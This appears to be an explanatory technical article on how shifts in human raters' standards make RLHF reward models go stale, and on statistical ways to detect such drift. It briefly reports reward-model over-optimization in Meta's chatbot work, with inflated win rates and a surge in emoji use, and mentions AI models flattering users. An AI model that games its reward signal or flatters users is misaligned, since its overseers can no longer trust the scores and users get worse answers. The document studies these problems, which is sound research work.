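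Changes in rating conventions are better documented in other rating systems. In June 2014, a freelance marketplace stopped asking employers whether they would hire a freelancer again and began asking how likely they were to recommend the freelancer, on a scale from 0 to 10. An analyst who converted both sets of answers to percentages and combined them into one series could mistake the effect of the new question for a change in employers' satisfaction.

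A change in how a platform calculates or displays scores can have a similar effect. *The Consequences of Rating Inflation on Platforms* analyzed a company that changed its rule for displaying ratings in one neighborhood. Average ratings there rose, and the differences between sellers shrank. *Inflation of online ratings can be beneficial and detrimental* (2022), a news summary of the research, reports that users saw higher ratings for all restaurants. The company kept its old rule elsewhere, so the increase can be attributed to the new one. However, the company changed what users saw, not what it told raters to do.

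Ofcom's rulings show a written standard changing on a known date. Ofcom published new research on public attitudes in September 2021 and acknowledged in its *Note to Broadcasters Research update* (2021) that its guidance on offensive language had stayed largely unchanged. In May 2022 it decided seven complaints using its 2016 research, which had applied when the programs aired, and told broadcasters to follow the 2021 research from then on (Ofcom's *Note to Broadcasters Offensive Language Breaches* (2022)). Two identical remarks broadcast shortly before and after the switch could therefore be judged by different standards, although public attitudes had hardly changed in between. Ofcom did not expect the research to change its approach fundamentally, so the practical difference may have been small.

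Developers may add a rule to their rating guidelines because the rated AI has a bad habit, such as flattering users. The resulting drift is then induced by the AI, even in raters who have never seen its answers.

### Slow changes and sudden ones

Norms usually change slowly. The five-point rise in New Zealanders' strongest objections to the N-word took four years, or about a tenth of a point a month. Such a shift should affect ratings of answers about race or religion, but not ratings of computer code. Events can speed up the change, as the pandemic did for insults aimed at Asian people, but it is still limited to particular subjects.

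A rating convention can spread as gradually as a social norm, but it applies to the scale itself, so scores for code and jokes should rise together. A revised guideline, by contrast, takes effect on a date the developer can look up. If it concerns only medical advice, only those ratings should jump, but a new definition of "four stars" can move every score at once.

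## How a reward model goes stale

By the time raters' norms or a developer's guidelines change, the developer may have a year of comparisons that reflect the earlier standard. Comparisons are expensive, so developers often add each new batch to the old ones and train the next reward model on all of them. That model isn't given the dates of the comparisons, so where earlier and later raters disagree about the same kind of answer, it can at best fit a mixture of their judgments. The developer then trains a policy against that reward model. A reward model can also go stale without new data if it stays in use while raters' standards change.

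### A higher bar for every answer

A bar that rises equally for all answers cancels out of pairwise comparisons, and it cancels again when the developer trains the policy. In the ideal solution that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use, the trained policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model's probability, $r$ is the reward, $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model, and $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Subtracting $c$ from every reward multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{-c/\lambda}$, so the policy stays the same. This holds even if $c$ differs from prompt to prompt, as long as every answer to a given prompt loses the same amount. For example, raters might become much stricter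 about medical answers and only slightly stricter about jokes.

This protection disappears when a developer trains on verdicts about single answers. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta developed its social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. To help select training data, Meta used a model that predicts whether a user will give an answer a thumbs up. Suppose users approve an answer of quality $q$ with probability $\sigma(q - r)$, where $r$ is their acceptance threshold, and $r$ rises from 1 to 2 over a year. At the start of the year, the chatbot writes answers of quality 2, and users approve 73% of them. By the end, a better version writes answers of quality 2.5, but the stricter users approve only 62%. A model fitted to all these verdicts will predict more approval for the older version's style, although users at any point in the year would have approved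 more of the newer answers.

Chen and colleagues found that voters on Chatbot Arena became harsher toward unchanged models, and they warn that absolute labels "carry a time stamp". Pooling labels from different periods, or using them to set a fixed quality threshold, mixes different standards.

Drift in raters' standards can also undermine cutoffs on a reward model's score. Nie and colleagues generated several answers to each prompt, scored them, and kept the best one as training data only if its score reached a preset cutoff. Suppose raters accept 80% of the answers at the cutoff when the developer chooses it, but only 65% a year later. A reward model that learns from comparisons will give those answers the same scores as before, so they still pass. Its scores can still identify the best answer, but the cutoff no longer shows whether that answer is good enough. Such cutoffs are fragile even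 without drift. Nie and colleagues found that scores were not comparable across prompts, because they often reflected features such as the length of the conversation.

Absolute verdicts can also determine which comparisons enter the dataset. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier family of chat models, raters doing safety work chose the better of two answers and also recorded which were safe. The developers excluded any comparison in which the preferred answer was unsafe and the other was safe. If raters became stricter about safety, they might make the same choices but mark more of the preferred answers unsafe. The developers would then discard comparisons they would previously have kept.

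### A change in weights

A change in criterion weights does not cancel. Suppose answer A scores 2 for accuracy and 0 for warmth, while answer B scores 1 for accuracy and 2 for warmth. Raters at first weight accuracy at 0.4 and warmth at 0.6, so A is worth 0.8 to them and B is worth 1.6. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, they prefer A with probability

$$\sigma(0.8 - 1.6) = 31\%$$

Later the weights shift to 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for warmth. A is now worth 1.6 and B is worth 1.2, so the probability becomes

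$$\sigma(1.6 - 1.2) = 60\%$$

A reward model that learns equally from both periods predicts the average, about 45%, and still ranks B first. That is almost the same prediction as for a rater who weights accuracy at 0.6 and warmth at 0.4, a standard the raters held in neither period.

The policy then amplifies the error. The table applies to a starting model that writes A and B equally often and can give no other answer, with $\lambda$ set to 0.1.

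| Labels in training | Score of A minus score of B | Predicted chance that raters prefer A | How often the trained policy writes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old only | −0.80 | 31% | 0.03% |
| Half old, half new | −0.18 | 45% | 14% |
| New only | +0.40 | 60% | 98% |

With half the labels out of date, the policy writes the warm answer 86% of the time, but a policy that used only new labels would almost never write it. The loss to users is smaller than this contrast suggests, because today's raters prefer A only mildly. They would choose the up-to-date policy's answer over the other policy's about 58% of the time.

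The reward model does not rank A first until new labels make up about 66% of the data. If raters' weights shifted suddenly after 12 months, a developer that collects comparisons at a steady rate and keeps them all would go on training on the old ranking for another 23 months.

But not every change in weights reverses a ranking. A leads B when accuracy has more than two-thirds of the weight, so raising that weight from 0.1 to 0.5 leaves B ahead, but raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 puts A ahead. If one answer is both more accurate and warmer, it wins whatever the weights are. A reward model can therefore be badly out of date on answers that involve a trade-off and still predict raters' choices well on a test set made up mostly of such easy comparisons.

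### When most labels are new

The mixture becomes harder to predict with more than two answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what a reward model learns when there is "hidden context", which is anything that affects verdicts but is missing from the model's input. One of their examples is a preference that depends on the month, with the date left out of the input. They proved that Bradley–Terry training then ranks answers by Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another answer from the set.

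Suppose the example also includes an answer C, with accuracy 0.5 and warmth 1.5, both lower than B's. For simplicity, assume raters always choose the answer with the higher weighted total. Early raters rank the answers B, C, A, and later raters rank them A, B, C. If 60% of the verdicts come from later raters, A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its average win rate is 70%. The reward model scores B highest, even though most verdicts comparing A and B, including all the recent ones, favor A.

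Without C in the dataset, the same 60% majority would have put A first, so the influence of old labels depends partly on which other answers the developer happened to include. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the Borda count as favoring broadly acceptable options over those that win head-to-head contests. That may be a good way to settle a disagreement among people who will all use the chatbot, but it is harder to defend when one side consists of last year's opinions.

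The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that every pair is compared equally often. Real datasets mostly compare answers from models of the same period, so the exact result may not hold for them.

Son and colleagues tested pooled training on language models under simulated drift. They used direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In one simulation, answers to survey questions moved gradually over 100 time steps from American opinion to that of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Ordinary training predicted the final opinions with about 55% accuracy, while a version that gave old data less weight reached more than 60%. Adding the date to each prompt made no meaningful difference, perhaps because the test date was not in the model's training data.

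Other simulations used no human raters and switched the labels abruptly from one automatic judge to another. Ordinary training fell as much as 20 percentage points behind the alternative when the switch was recent and affected most of the data, because it learned mainly the old preferences. But when the two judges disagreed on no more than 70% of the comparisons, ordinary training did about as well as the alternative. Seventy percent is far more disagreement than human drift typically produces, so these results show that pooling old and new labels can fail, but not that it fails under the slower changes seen in real raters.

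### Kidney allocation over several days

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from people who were not rating an AI. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants could complete up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each within two weeks. Six scenarios appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the positions of the patients shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognize. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid responses in at least three sessions.

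On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated scenario 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the scenario. They were most consistent when seven features favored one patient and one favored the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly split. Changing weights would produce this pattern, since they can reverse a choice only when it involves a trade-off. But random error would also produce it, because a small error can change a close decision.

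Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Among participants with the least stable answers and models, the estimated importance of the features shifted considerably. Some of that shift may be noise, because estimates from 60 comparisons would vary somewhat even if the person's weights did not change. The measure also adds up the changes from one session to the next, so it can only grow.

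The instability made people harder to predict. The researchers trained a Bradley–Terry model on 80% of each participant's answers and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least stable participants than for the 147 most stable ones. The gap was five points for a language model trained on all participants' pooled answers. Much of this gap would exist without drift, since a person who answers inconsistently is hard to predict even a minute later.

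Keswani and colleagues came closer to showing staleness in a second test, which trained a model on one session and measured its errors on later ones. For the least stable participants, errors rose with the number of questions since training in three of the four settings, and the rise narrowly missed significance in the fourth. The increases were smaller for everyone else. If a participant's standard had stayed fixed and their answers had remained equally predictable, a model that had captured that standard should have kept the same error rate. But errors would also have risen if participants grew tired and answered more randomly in later sessions, even if their standards had not changed. The repeated scenarios could help separate these cases. Someone who gives one answer twice on Monday and the opposite answer twice on Thursday has probably changed their mind, while someone who contradicts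 themselves on both days probably has not.

The choices were hypothetical, and the participants were laypeople, not transplant doctors. The study also spanned only days, whereas a reward model may learn from months of data. Keswani and colleagues expect that preferences might change more over longer periods, but they did not test this.

### Unfamiliar answers and over-optimization

A reward model can also give a policy the wrong rewards while raters' standards stay the same. Training may lead the policy to write answers unlike any that raters compared, so the reward model has to extrapolate. This is distribution shift, which can also happen when users start to ask different questions. In over-optimization, the policy learns to produce answers that score well because of the reward model's mistakes. If raters tended to like answers with a few emoji, for example, the policy might fill every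 sentence with them.

Developers have long retrained reward models because of distribution shift. Meta collected preference data for Llama 2 in weekly batches and trained five versions of the chat model. Before training each new version, Meta gathered comparisons of answers from the latest one, because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on answers unlike those it has seen. The paper *Llama 2* does not attribute this loss of accuracy to any change in the raters.

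A reward model's accuracy can also fall because the answers get closer in quality. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model agreed with raters on 81% of comparisons in which they found one answer significantly better, but on only 55% when the difference was negligible or they were unsure. If both answers in a typical pair improve until they are about equally good, accuracy will drop even if raters' standards stay the same.

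In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied repeated training with a large, fixed reward model in place of human raters. In each of four rounds, this simulated rater labelled answers from the latest policy, and the researchers trained a smaller reward model on the labels and a new policy against the smaller model. In the first round, policies that strayed far from the starting model ended up with negative scores from the simulated rater. Later rounds largely prevented this collapse, but the gains tapered off after the third, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth. Since the simulated rater never changed, none of these failures came from a change in the rater's standards.

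Reward models trained on the data from all rounds together performed best. Every old label in this simulation was still correct, so pooling added useful examples and its only drawback was extra computing time. If the simulated rater's weights had changed between rounds, pooling would also have added outdated labels. The result therefore supports keeping old data when standards are stable, but does not establish what to do when they drift.

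Nie and colleagues report a real case in which these explanations are hard to tell apart. They trained reward models for Meta's chatbots, each on all the comparisons available by a given date in 2024, and tested every model on four batches of comparisons. The table shows the percentage of raters' choices that each model predicted correctly when raters compared answers within saved conversations. Random guessing would score 50%.

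| Latest batch in training | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

The September model was 15 points less accurate on a batch from less than four weeks later. Although this drop looks like a reward model going stale, raters probably had not reversed their preferences about the same kinds of answers. The December model fit the newer batches and also predicted the September choices slightly better than the September model did. A single model should have struggled to match both if preferences had reversed. In the accuracy-and-warmth example, a model that ranks B first agrees with 69% of the old choices but only 40% of the new ones.

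Distribution shift therefore better explains most of the drop. Nie and colleagues say the batches are compatible because they kept the annotation guidelines largely unchanged. Part of the improvement on each new batch may come from familiarity with its topics and conversations. Some drift in standards is also consistent with the table. Each version of the chatbot had recognizable habits, and a large reward model could infer from them roughly when raters made a comparison, then apply a different standard to each period.

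The same project includes a probable case of over-optimization. When Meta tested version 12 of the chatbot, the reward model scored its answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, but only 43.7% of the time on internal prompts. In a seven-day experiment with real users, the share of people who engaged with the chatbot hardly changed, but those who did engaged 2.9% less. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had overfitted to the reward model, and afterwards they aimed to keep such win rates below 65%. Emoji use had also risen sharply around this version, and the developers revised the annotation guidelines to reduce it, so any resulting change in verdicts was induced drift.

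A stale reward model could have produced a similarly high score and poor reception. To distinguish the possible causes, current raters could judge the original training comparisons again. If the cause was distribution shift or over-optimization, they should mostly repeat the old verdicts, because the reward model was right about those answers and wrong about others. If the weight raters give to different qualities had changed, they would reverse some of the verdicts that the reward model had learned correctly.

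A stale reward model can also reduce the supply of data that would correct it, because developers collect new comparisons largely on the latest policy's answers. In the accuracy-and-warmth example, a policy trained only on old labels writes answer A about once in 3,000 answers. Raters who had come to prefer A would almost never see it next to B, so they could rarely show that their standard had changed. Drawing the two answers from different models makes such comparisons more likely. Meta did this for Llama 2 and also varied the randomness of the answers to make the comparisons more diverse.

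## Detecting drift

Ordinary training data may never show that raters' standards have changed, so developers who want to detect drift have to look for it deliberately. The cheapest method is to monitor existing ratings, and the most informative is to have raters judge the same answers again in every period.

### Raw averages

A monthly approval rate can be calculated from the ratings already collected. A large move in it shows that something has changed, though not what, and the rate can stay steady when changes cancel out.

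Averages are also noisy when batches are small. In the evaluation of the interviewing agent Zara, the last batch had only 35 recordings when Zhang and Esposito collected the data. None contained a critical failure, so the firm's summary showed a rate of 0.0%. After smoothing across batches, Zhang and Esposito put the rate two weeks earlier at 2.5%. If the true rate was still 2.5%, a batch of 35 would contain no critical failures about 41% of the time. Comparing only the first and last months would also have been misleading, because the smoothed rate began at 2.8% and peaked at 6.3% in May before it fell.

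### Agreement between raters

A developer can also have several raters judge each new answer and track how often they agree. If agreement falls, some raters may have become stricter while others haven't, or raters may have started to interpret an instruction differently.

Steady agreement among raters is much less informative, because raters who all become stricter together, as a workforce under the same strain might, can still agree with one another.

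Correlation can also miss drift when it compares old scores with new ones. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, studied language models that score other models' answers. When Li told one of these judges to score more strictly, its average score for helpfulness fell by 0.152 on a scale from 0 to 1. The correlation between its old and new scores was still 0.90 because it ranked the answers much as before, even though it gave exactly the same score to only 45% of them.

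The level of the scores needs its own test. In *Reliability of Listener Judgments of Infant Vocal Imitation*, listeners rated the same material in five trials, and the researchers tested each listener's rating level separately from the correlation between trials. One listener's ratings did not differ significantly between the first and second trials (p = 0.349), but they did between the first and third (p = 0.006).

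### Hidden repeats

A hidden repeat is an answer that a rater has already judged and later sees again, unannounced, among new work. Repeats can reveal that every rater has become stricter, because the developer can compare each person's new verdict with their old one. But people also contradict themselves by chance, so the developer has to check whether the reversals go mostly in one direction.

McNemar's test can detect drift when the same answers are rated twice and the verdict has two options. It excludes the answers that got the same verdict both times and counts the reversals in each direction. Without drift, a reversal is equally likely to go either way, so the counts should look like heads and tails from a fair coin.

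*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a study of annoying sentences, includes a small audit of this kind. Two of its authors each labeled 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" as annoying, legitimate or unsure, in two batches. In each batch, 40 early items reappeared later under new identifiers, for a total of 80 repeats per person.

| | First annotator | Second annotator |
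|---|---|---|
| Repeats with the same label | 61 of 80 | 67 of 80 |
| Changed to "annoying" | 3 | 2 |
| Changed from "annoying" | 4 | 0 |
| McNemar's test | p = 1 | p = 0.5 |

The first annotator changed 19 labels, with about as many changes into "annoying" as out of it. Inconsistency about borderline cases would produce this pattern even if the annotator's standard hadn't drifted. The second annotator's changes show no clear sign of drift either.

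However, the audit could only have detected a large drift. McNemar's test needs at least six reversals to reach significance at the 5% level, and with six or seven, all must go in the same direction. The first annotator had seven reversals. The second had only two, for which the smallest possible p-value is 0.5.

Changes between the other labels can matter too. The second annotator changed eight items from unsure to legitimate and three from legitimate to unsure, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.23 on the same test). To test several categories at once, an analyst can use the Stuart–Maxwell test, which generalizes McNemar's. *Psychometric characterization of the obstetric communication assessment tool for medical education* used it to test for differences between raters.

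The repeats also could not detect the most suspicious change in the data. The second annotator called 5.6% of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. Every repeat was in the same batch as its original, so none could show whether the annotator's standards had changed between batches. The first annotator labeled the same items and called 11.5% and 11.6% annoying. If the second batch had contained more annoying sentences, the first annotator's rate would probably have risen too, so the second annotator may well have become stricter. But the two were often annoyed by different sentences, so the comparison is inconclusive. Repeating some first-batch items in the second batch would have been a better test.

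Hidden repeats only cover raters who stay, so they can't show how newcomers differ from the people they replaced. They can also miss drift, because a rater who recognizes an answer may repeat the earlier verdict to be consistent. A longer gap between ratings makes recognition less likely, but more raters will have left by then.

### Raters who overlap across batches

If some raters work on several batches, an analyst can compare the severity of raters who never worked at the same time. Suppose A and B both rate April's answers, and B and C both rate May's. The analyst can compare A with B using April's ratings and B with C using May's, then combine the two results to compare A with C. The analyst can then remove the effect of a changing roster from the averages. This method requires an unbroken chain of shared batches, and within each batch the assignment of answers to raters must not depend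 on how good or difficult the answers are.

Not every rater has to mark every item. Li, Wang and Xie (2020), in *Cognitive Diagnostic Models for Rater Effects*, simulated ten raters marking 500 students. Having three raters mark each student instead of all ten cut the marking by 70% and raised the average error in the model's estimates from 0.16 to about 0.23.

Overlap reveals differences between raters, including one rater's drift relative to another, but not drift they share. Zhang and Esposito had to assume that their reviewers did not drift together. They also calculated the trend from reviewer A's scores alone and got 0.124 standard deviations a month, slightly above their adjusted estimate of 0.102. This check avoids any error in the adjustment for reviewer B, but A's scores would have risen in the same way if A had gradually become more lenient.

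### Estimating each rater's severity over time

Exam researchers often analyze overlapping ratings with the many-facet Rasch model. It treats a score as the joint result of several "facets", such as the work and the rater. The basic version gives each rater one fixed severity. A later version gives each rater a separate severity for each period:

$$\log \frac{P_{jrt}(k)}{P_{jrt}(k-1)} = D\,(\theta_j - \beta_{rt} - d_k)$$

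Here $P_{jrt}(k)$ is the probability that rater $r$ gives answer $j$ a score of $k$ in period $t$. The answer's quality is $\theta_j$, and the rater's severity in that period is $\beta_{rt}$. The step parameter $d_k$ is the difficulty of getting a score of $k$ instead of $k-1$, and the constant $D = 1.7$ sets the scale.

Suppose an answer has a quality of 1, and the step between scores of 3 and 4 has a difficulty of 0. A rater with a severity of 0 who gives one of those two scores will give the 4 about 85% of the time. If the rater's severity rises to 0.5, this falls to 70%.

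When each period's severity is a separate unknown, a day with few ratings gives a poor estimate. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, addressed this by making each period's severity depend on the one before:

$$\beta_{r1} \sim N(0, 1), \qquad \beta_{rt} \sim N(\beta_{r,t-1},\, \sigma_r) \quad \text{for } t > 1$$

$N(a, b)$ is a normal distribution with mean $a$ and standard deviation $b$. A rater's severity in the first period comes from a distribution centered on 0, and in each later period from one centered on the previous period's value. $\sigma_r$ measures how far rater $r$ typically moves from one period to the next. If the rater is steady, $\sigma_r is close to zero and the model can use other periods to estimate severity in a period with little data, but other periods count for less if the rater is erratic and $\sigma_r$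 is larger.

The prior on $\sigma_r$ is log-normal with a median of about 0.14, so most raters are expected to move little. Each rater also has separate step parameters, $d_{rk}$, because people use a scale differently. For example, one rater may avoid the extremes, while another rarely gives a 2 or a 4. The step parameters and the answers' qualities, $\theta_j$, all have $N(0, 1)$ priors.

Uto tested the model on 134 essays by Japanese university students. Ten raters marked all the essays on a five-point scale over four days, in a different random order for each rater. Five more raters followed instructions to mark in unusual ways, which gave Uto known patterns to look for. One was told to become stricter each day, and that rater's estimated severity rose from −1.19 to 0.32. Another was told to become more lenient, and that rater's estimated severity fell from 0.73 to −0.03. Most of the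 ten ordinary raters stayed fairly steady, although one changed noticeably from day to day.

Uto used two measures of fit, WAIC and WBIC, to see how much the link between days improved the model. Lower values are better on both. WAIC estimates how well a model would predict new ratings, while WBIC approximates how probable the collected ratings are under the model.

| Model | WAIC | WBIC |
|---|---|---|
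| Shared steps, days independent | 4,952 | 2,908 |
| Shared steps, days linked | 4,924 | 2,844 |
| Separate steps for each rater, days independent | 4,687 | 2,879 |
| Separate steps for each rater, days linked | 4,662 | 2,822 |

Linking the days improved both WAIC and WBIC, whether or not raters had separate steps. It also improved both for the ten ordinary raters alone, so the gain did not depend on the raters who drifted on purpose. Separate steps improved WAIC about ten times as much as the link did, but the link improved WBIC more than separate steps did.

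The link showed its clearest benefit in simulations, where Uto knew the true severities. It reduced the average error in estimated severity from 0.244 to 0.165 when every rater marked every essay, and from 0.401 to 0.277 when only two raters marked each essay. The second case is closer to commercial rating work, where few people see each answer.

Like the simpler threshold model, this one can't separate stricter raters from worse answers unless something links the periods. Uto's design linked them because one rater might mark an essay on the first day and another might mark the same essay on the fourth. If all the raters had become stricter together, essays would have received lower scores from the raters who marked them later.

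Raters usually score new chatbot answers each month, so there are no shared answers to connect one month's ratings to the next. The statistical model would still estimate the raters' severity, but its estimates would depend on the assumption that answers in every period come from the same distribution. If the chatbot had improved, an analyst might wrongly conclude that all the raters had become more lenient.

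Raters who work in both periods can drift too, so they do not solve this problem. In *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, an earlier simulation study, Uto changed the characteristics of some of the raters who linked two exams, because such changes often happen between exams in practice.

### Anchor items

Anchor items are fixed answers that raters score again at later dates, which lets the developer compare ratings across time. The developer mixes them in with new answers so that raters don't treat them differently. Changes in the anchors' ratings reflect both drift shared across raters and the effect of rater turnover. The pairs of frozen models on Chatbot Arena were partial anchors, since the models stayed fixed but the prompts changed.

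The choice of anchors determines which changes they can show. If raters raise their threshold, their verdicts change only on borderline answers, so a set of only excellent and terrible anchors would show no drift. A set of only borderline anchors would show it quickly but exaggerate its effect on ordinary work. One solution is to include extra borderline answers and then weight each type of answer in the average by its share in real use.

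The set should include pairs of answers as well as single answers, since each can reveal a change that the other doesn't. The most useful pairs involve a trade-off, such as one answer that is more accurate and another that is warmer.

Drift on one topic can be hard to see in the overall result. Suppose 5% of the anchors concern religion, and the rejection rate for those anchors rises by 20 percentage points. The rate for the whole set then rises by only one point. Li's method also pools all topics, so it is less sensitive to a judge that has changed only on one topic, such as answers about code.

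Anchors can also become outdated. An answer that names a country's current president may become false after an election, and raters whose standard hasn't changed should then reject it. Developers can avoid this by choosing prompts whose correct answers are unlikely to change.

### How many ratings it takes

Suppose raters reject 17.1% of the anchor items in one period, the average share of "both are bad" votes in the study by Chen and colleagues, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 22.1%. At the study's main estimate of 1.71 points a month, that five-point rise would take about three months.

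The developer tests at the 5% level, which means a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. Write $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the two rejection rates. If every rating is independent, the number needed in each period is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.314}{0.05^2} \approx 985$$

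The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Smaller changes need many more ratings because the formula divides by the square of the change. Detecting a single month's rise of 1.71 points would take about 7,900 ratings per period.

Real ratings are seldom independent, which can change the requirement considerably:

| Situation | Ratings needed per period |
|---|---|
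| Every rating independent | 985 |
| Each rater gives 20 ratings, with a correlation of 0.05 | 1,920 |
| Same raters judge the same answers in both periods, and 20% of verdicts reverse | 630 |
| Weekly shocks of two points, four weeks per period | 2,650 |
| Weekly shocks of two points, one week per period | No number is enough |

In the second row, each period has different raters. The correction that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use for groups of raters also applies to one person's correlated verdicts, and here it multiplies the requirement by $1 + 19 \times 0.05 = 1.95$. Ten raters can never provide more information than 200 independent ratings ($10/0.05$), however many answers each judges.

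Repeated raters help if they judge the same answers both times, because a rater's usual strictness then affects both verdicts equally. The figure of 630 is based on 12.5% of verdicts changing from acceptance to rejection and 7.5% changing the other way. This total of 20% is plausible, since the two annotators changed their labels on 24% and 16% of repeats. The developer would need fewer ratings if raters reversed fewer verdicts by chance, and more if some raters became much stricter than others, because each rater's changes would then be correlated.

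A weekly shock is anything that moves most verdicts in the same week, such as a deadline or a news story. In the last two rows, shocks shift the rejection rate independently each week, with a standard deviation of two points. If the developer compares one week in March with one in June, the shocks alone give the difference a standard error of 2.8 points. Detecting a five-point rise with 80% power requires a standard error of at most 1.8, so no number of ratings in those two weeks would be enough. Spreading the ratings over four weeks in each period lets the shocks partly average out.

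### Monitoring without a fixed end date

The calculation assumes that the developer compares two periods once. A developer who watches for drift usually checks repeatedly, and each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm when nothing has changed.

Li ran a conventional rolling-window test after every new observation on streams of scores without drift. The test raised a false alarm 75% of the time with one dataset and 67% with another.

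The method in *Who Drifted* allows continuous checking. A language model scores a product's answers as they come in. At regular intervals the same judge also scores an anchor item, chosen at random from a fixed set that people have already scored. The method tracks the gap between the judge's score $y$ and the human score $h$, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and rescales it to lie between 0 and 1 as well:

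$$g_i = \frac{y_i - h_i + 1}{2}$$

Before monitoring starts, the judge scores the whole anchor set, which gives an average gap of $g_0$. The running measure of evidence then works like a gambler's wealth. It starts at 1, and each new anchor score multiplies it by

$$e_i = 1 + \lambda_i\,(g_0 - g_i)$$

This version is a bet that the judge has become harsher. Wealth grows when the judge scores an anchor lower than expected and shrinks when it scores one higher. The size of the bet, $\lambda_i$, may depend only on earlier results. If the judge hasn't changed, the expected value of $e_i$ is exactly 1, so no betting strategy makes money on average.

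A theorem by Jean Ville then limits false alarms. If the bets are fair, the chance that wealth ever reaches a level $b$ is at most $1/b$, however long the betting goes on. With a single bet and an alarm level of 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%. Li monitored five criteria in both directions, which makes ten bets. With an alarm level of 100 for each, the total risk is at most 10%.

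With a bet of $\lambda = 1$, a fall of 0.15 in a judge's scores lowers the rescaled gap by 0.075, so wealth grows by 7.5% with each anchor. If every anchor showed exactly that drop, wealth would pass 100 after 64 anchors. Real scores vary, which slows the growth. When Li gave a judge the stricter instructions, the method typically raised the alarm after about 74 anchor scores with one dataset and 41 with the other, where the instructions lowered scores more.

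Detecting subtler changes takes more anchors. Li replaced the judge with a newer model that scored answers up to 0.072 points higher. The method detected the replacement in 4 of 60 simulated streams when it used 50 anchors and re-scored one for every 20 answers, and in all 60 when it used 200 anchors and re-scored one for every five. With the second dataset, the 200-anchor setup detected it in 50 of 60.

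Too few anchors can also lead to the wrong diagnosis. Li ran a second evidence measure on the product's scores, which fall if the product gets worse or the judge gets harsher. After a large artificial change in the judge, the sparse anchors usually detected the change too late, and the method wrongly concluded in 48 of 60 streams that the product had declined. With the larger number of anchors, it never made this mistake in those streams.

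### Monitoring people

Li built the method for model judges, but the same bets can work on human verdicts. The old human scores are then only a baseline, so they don't have to be correct.

Raters may remember the anchors. If each rater saw four of 200 anchors a week, nobody would see the same one twice within 50 weeks. But the developer would then mostly be comparing different people's verdicts on each anchor, and detecting drift that way takes more ratings than having the same people rate the anchors again.

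Raters also tire, so the timing of anchors matters. If raters always get anchors at the start of a shift, the results won't show fatigue later in the shift. If they get anchors early in their shifts in March but late in their shifts in June, fatigue may look like a lasting change in standards. Placing anchors at random points in every shift avoids both problems.

The limit on false alarms is also harder to guarantee with people, because it requires the expected verdict to stay at the baseline regardless of what has happened so far. A week of unusual strain breaks that condition and may trigger an alarm even if standards return to normal the week after. Treating each week's average as a single bet reduces the problem but slows detection.

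A developer's human baseline is also an estimate, whereas the baseline in Li's experiments was exact because the original judge had scored every anchor. If a developer estimates a rejection rate of 17.1% from 1,000 independent human ratings, the standard error is about 1.2 percentage points. A test that runs long enough will eventually raise an alarm because of that error, even if raters haven't changed.

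The developer can guard against this by betting only on an increase larger than some margin. Li allowed a margin of 0.05 for a similar reason when monitoring the product's scores. A margin delays the alarm, however. Suppose the true rejection rate has risen from 17.1% to 22.1%, and the alarm level is 20. With an exact baseline and the best possible bets, the alarm would take roughly 360 independent ratings, or nearly 1,100 with a margin of two points.

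## Telling independent drift from drift the AI caused

When approval of the anchor items falls, the developer knows that verdicts have drifted but not whether the chatbot caused it.

*DeepDrummer* (2020) describes an experiment that anticipated part of this problem. Its system learned a person's taste in drum loops from 80 ratings. Because people might like 20% of the loops at first and 35% at the end even if the system had learned nothing, the designers had users rate loops from earlier and later versions together in a separate phase. Comparing the versions on the same occasion shows whether the system improved, but not whether hearing the loops had changed the person's taste. Testing that would also have required ratings from similar people who had not heard them.

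### Exposed and unexposed raters

Suppose two similar groups of raters judge the same anchor items in January and again in June. Between those dates, one group uses the chatbot every day and the other doesn't use it.

| | January approval | June approval | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed raters | 60% | 58% | −2 points |
| Unexposed raters | 60% | 52% | −8 points |

The unexposed raters supply the missing number, which is what June's approval would have been without the chatbot. If the exposed raters would also have fallen to 52%, their change divides as follows:

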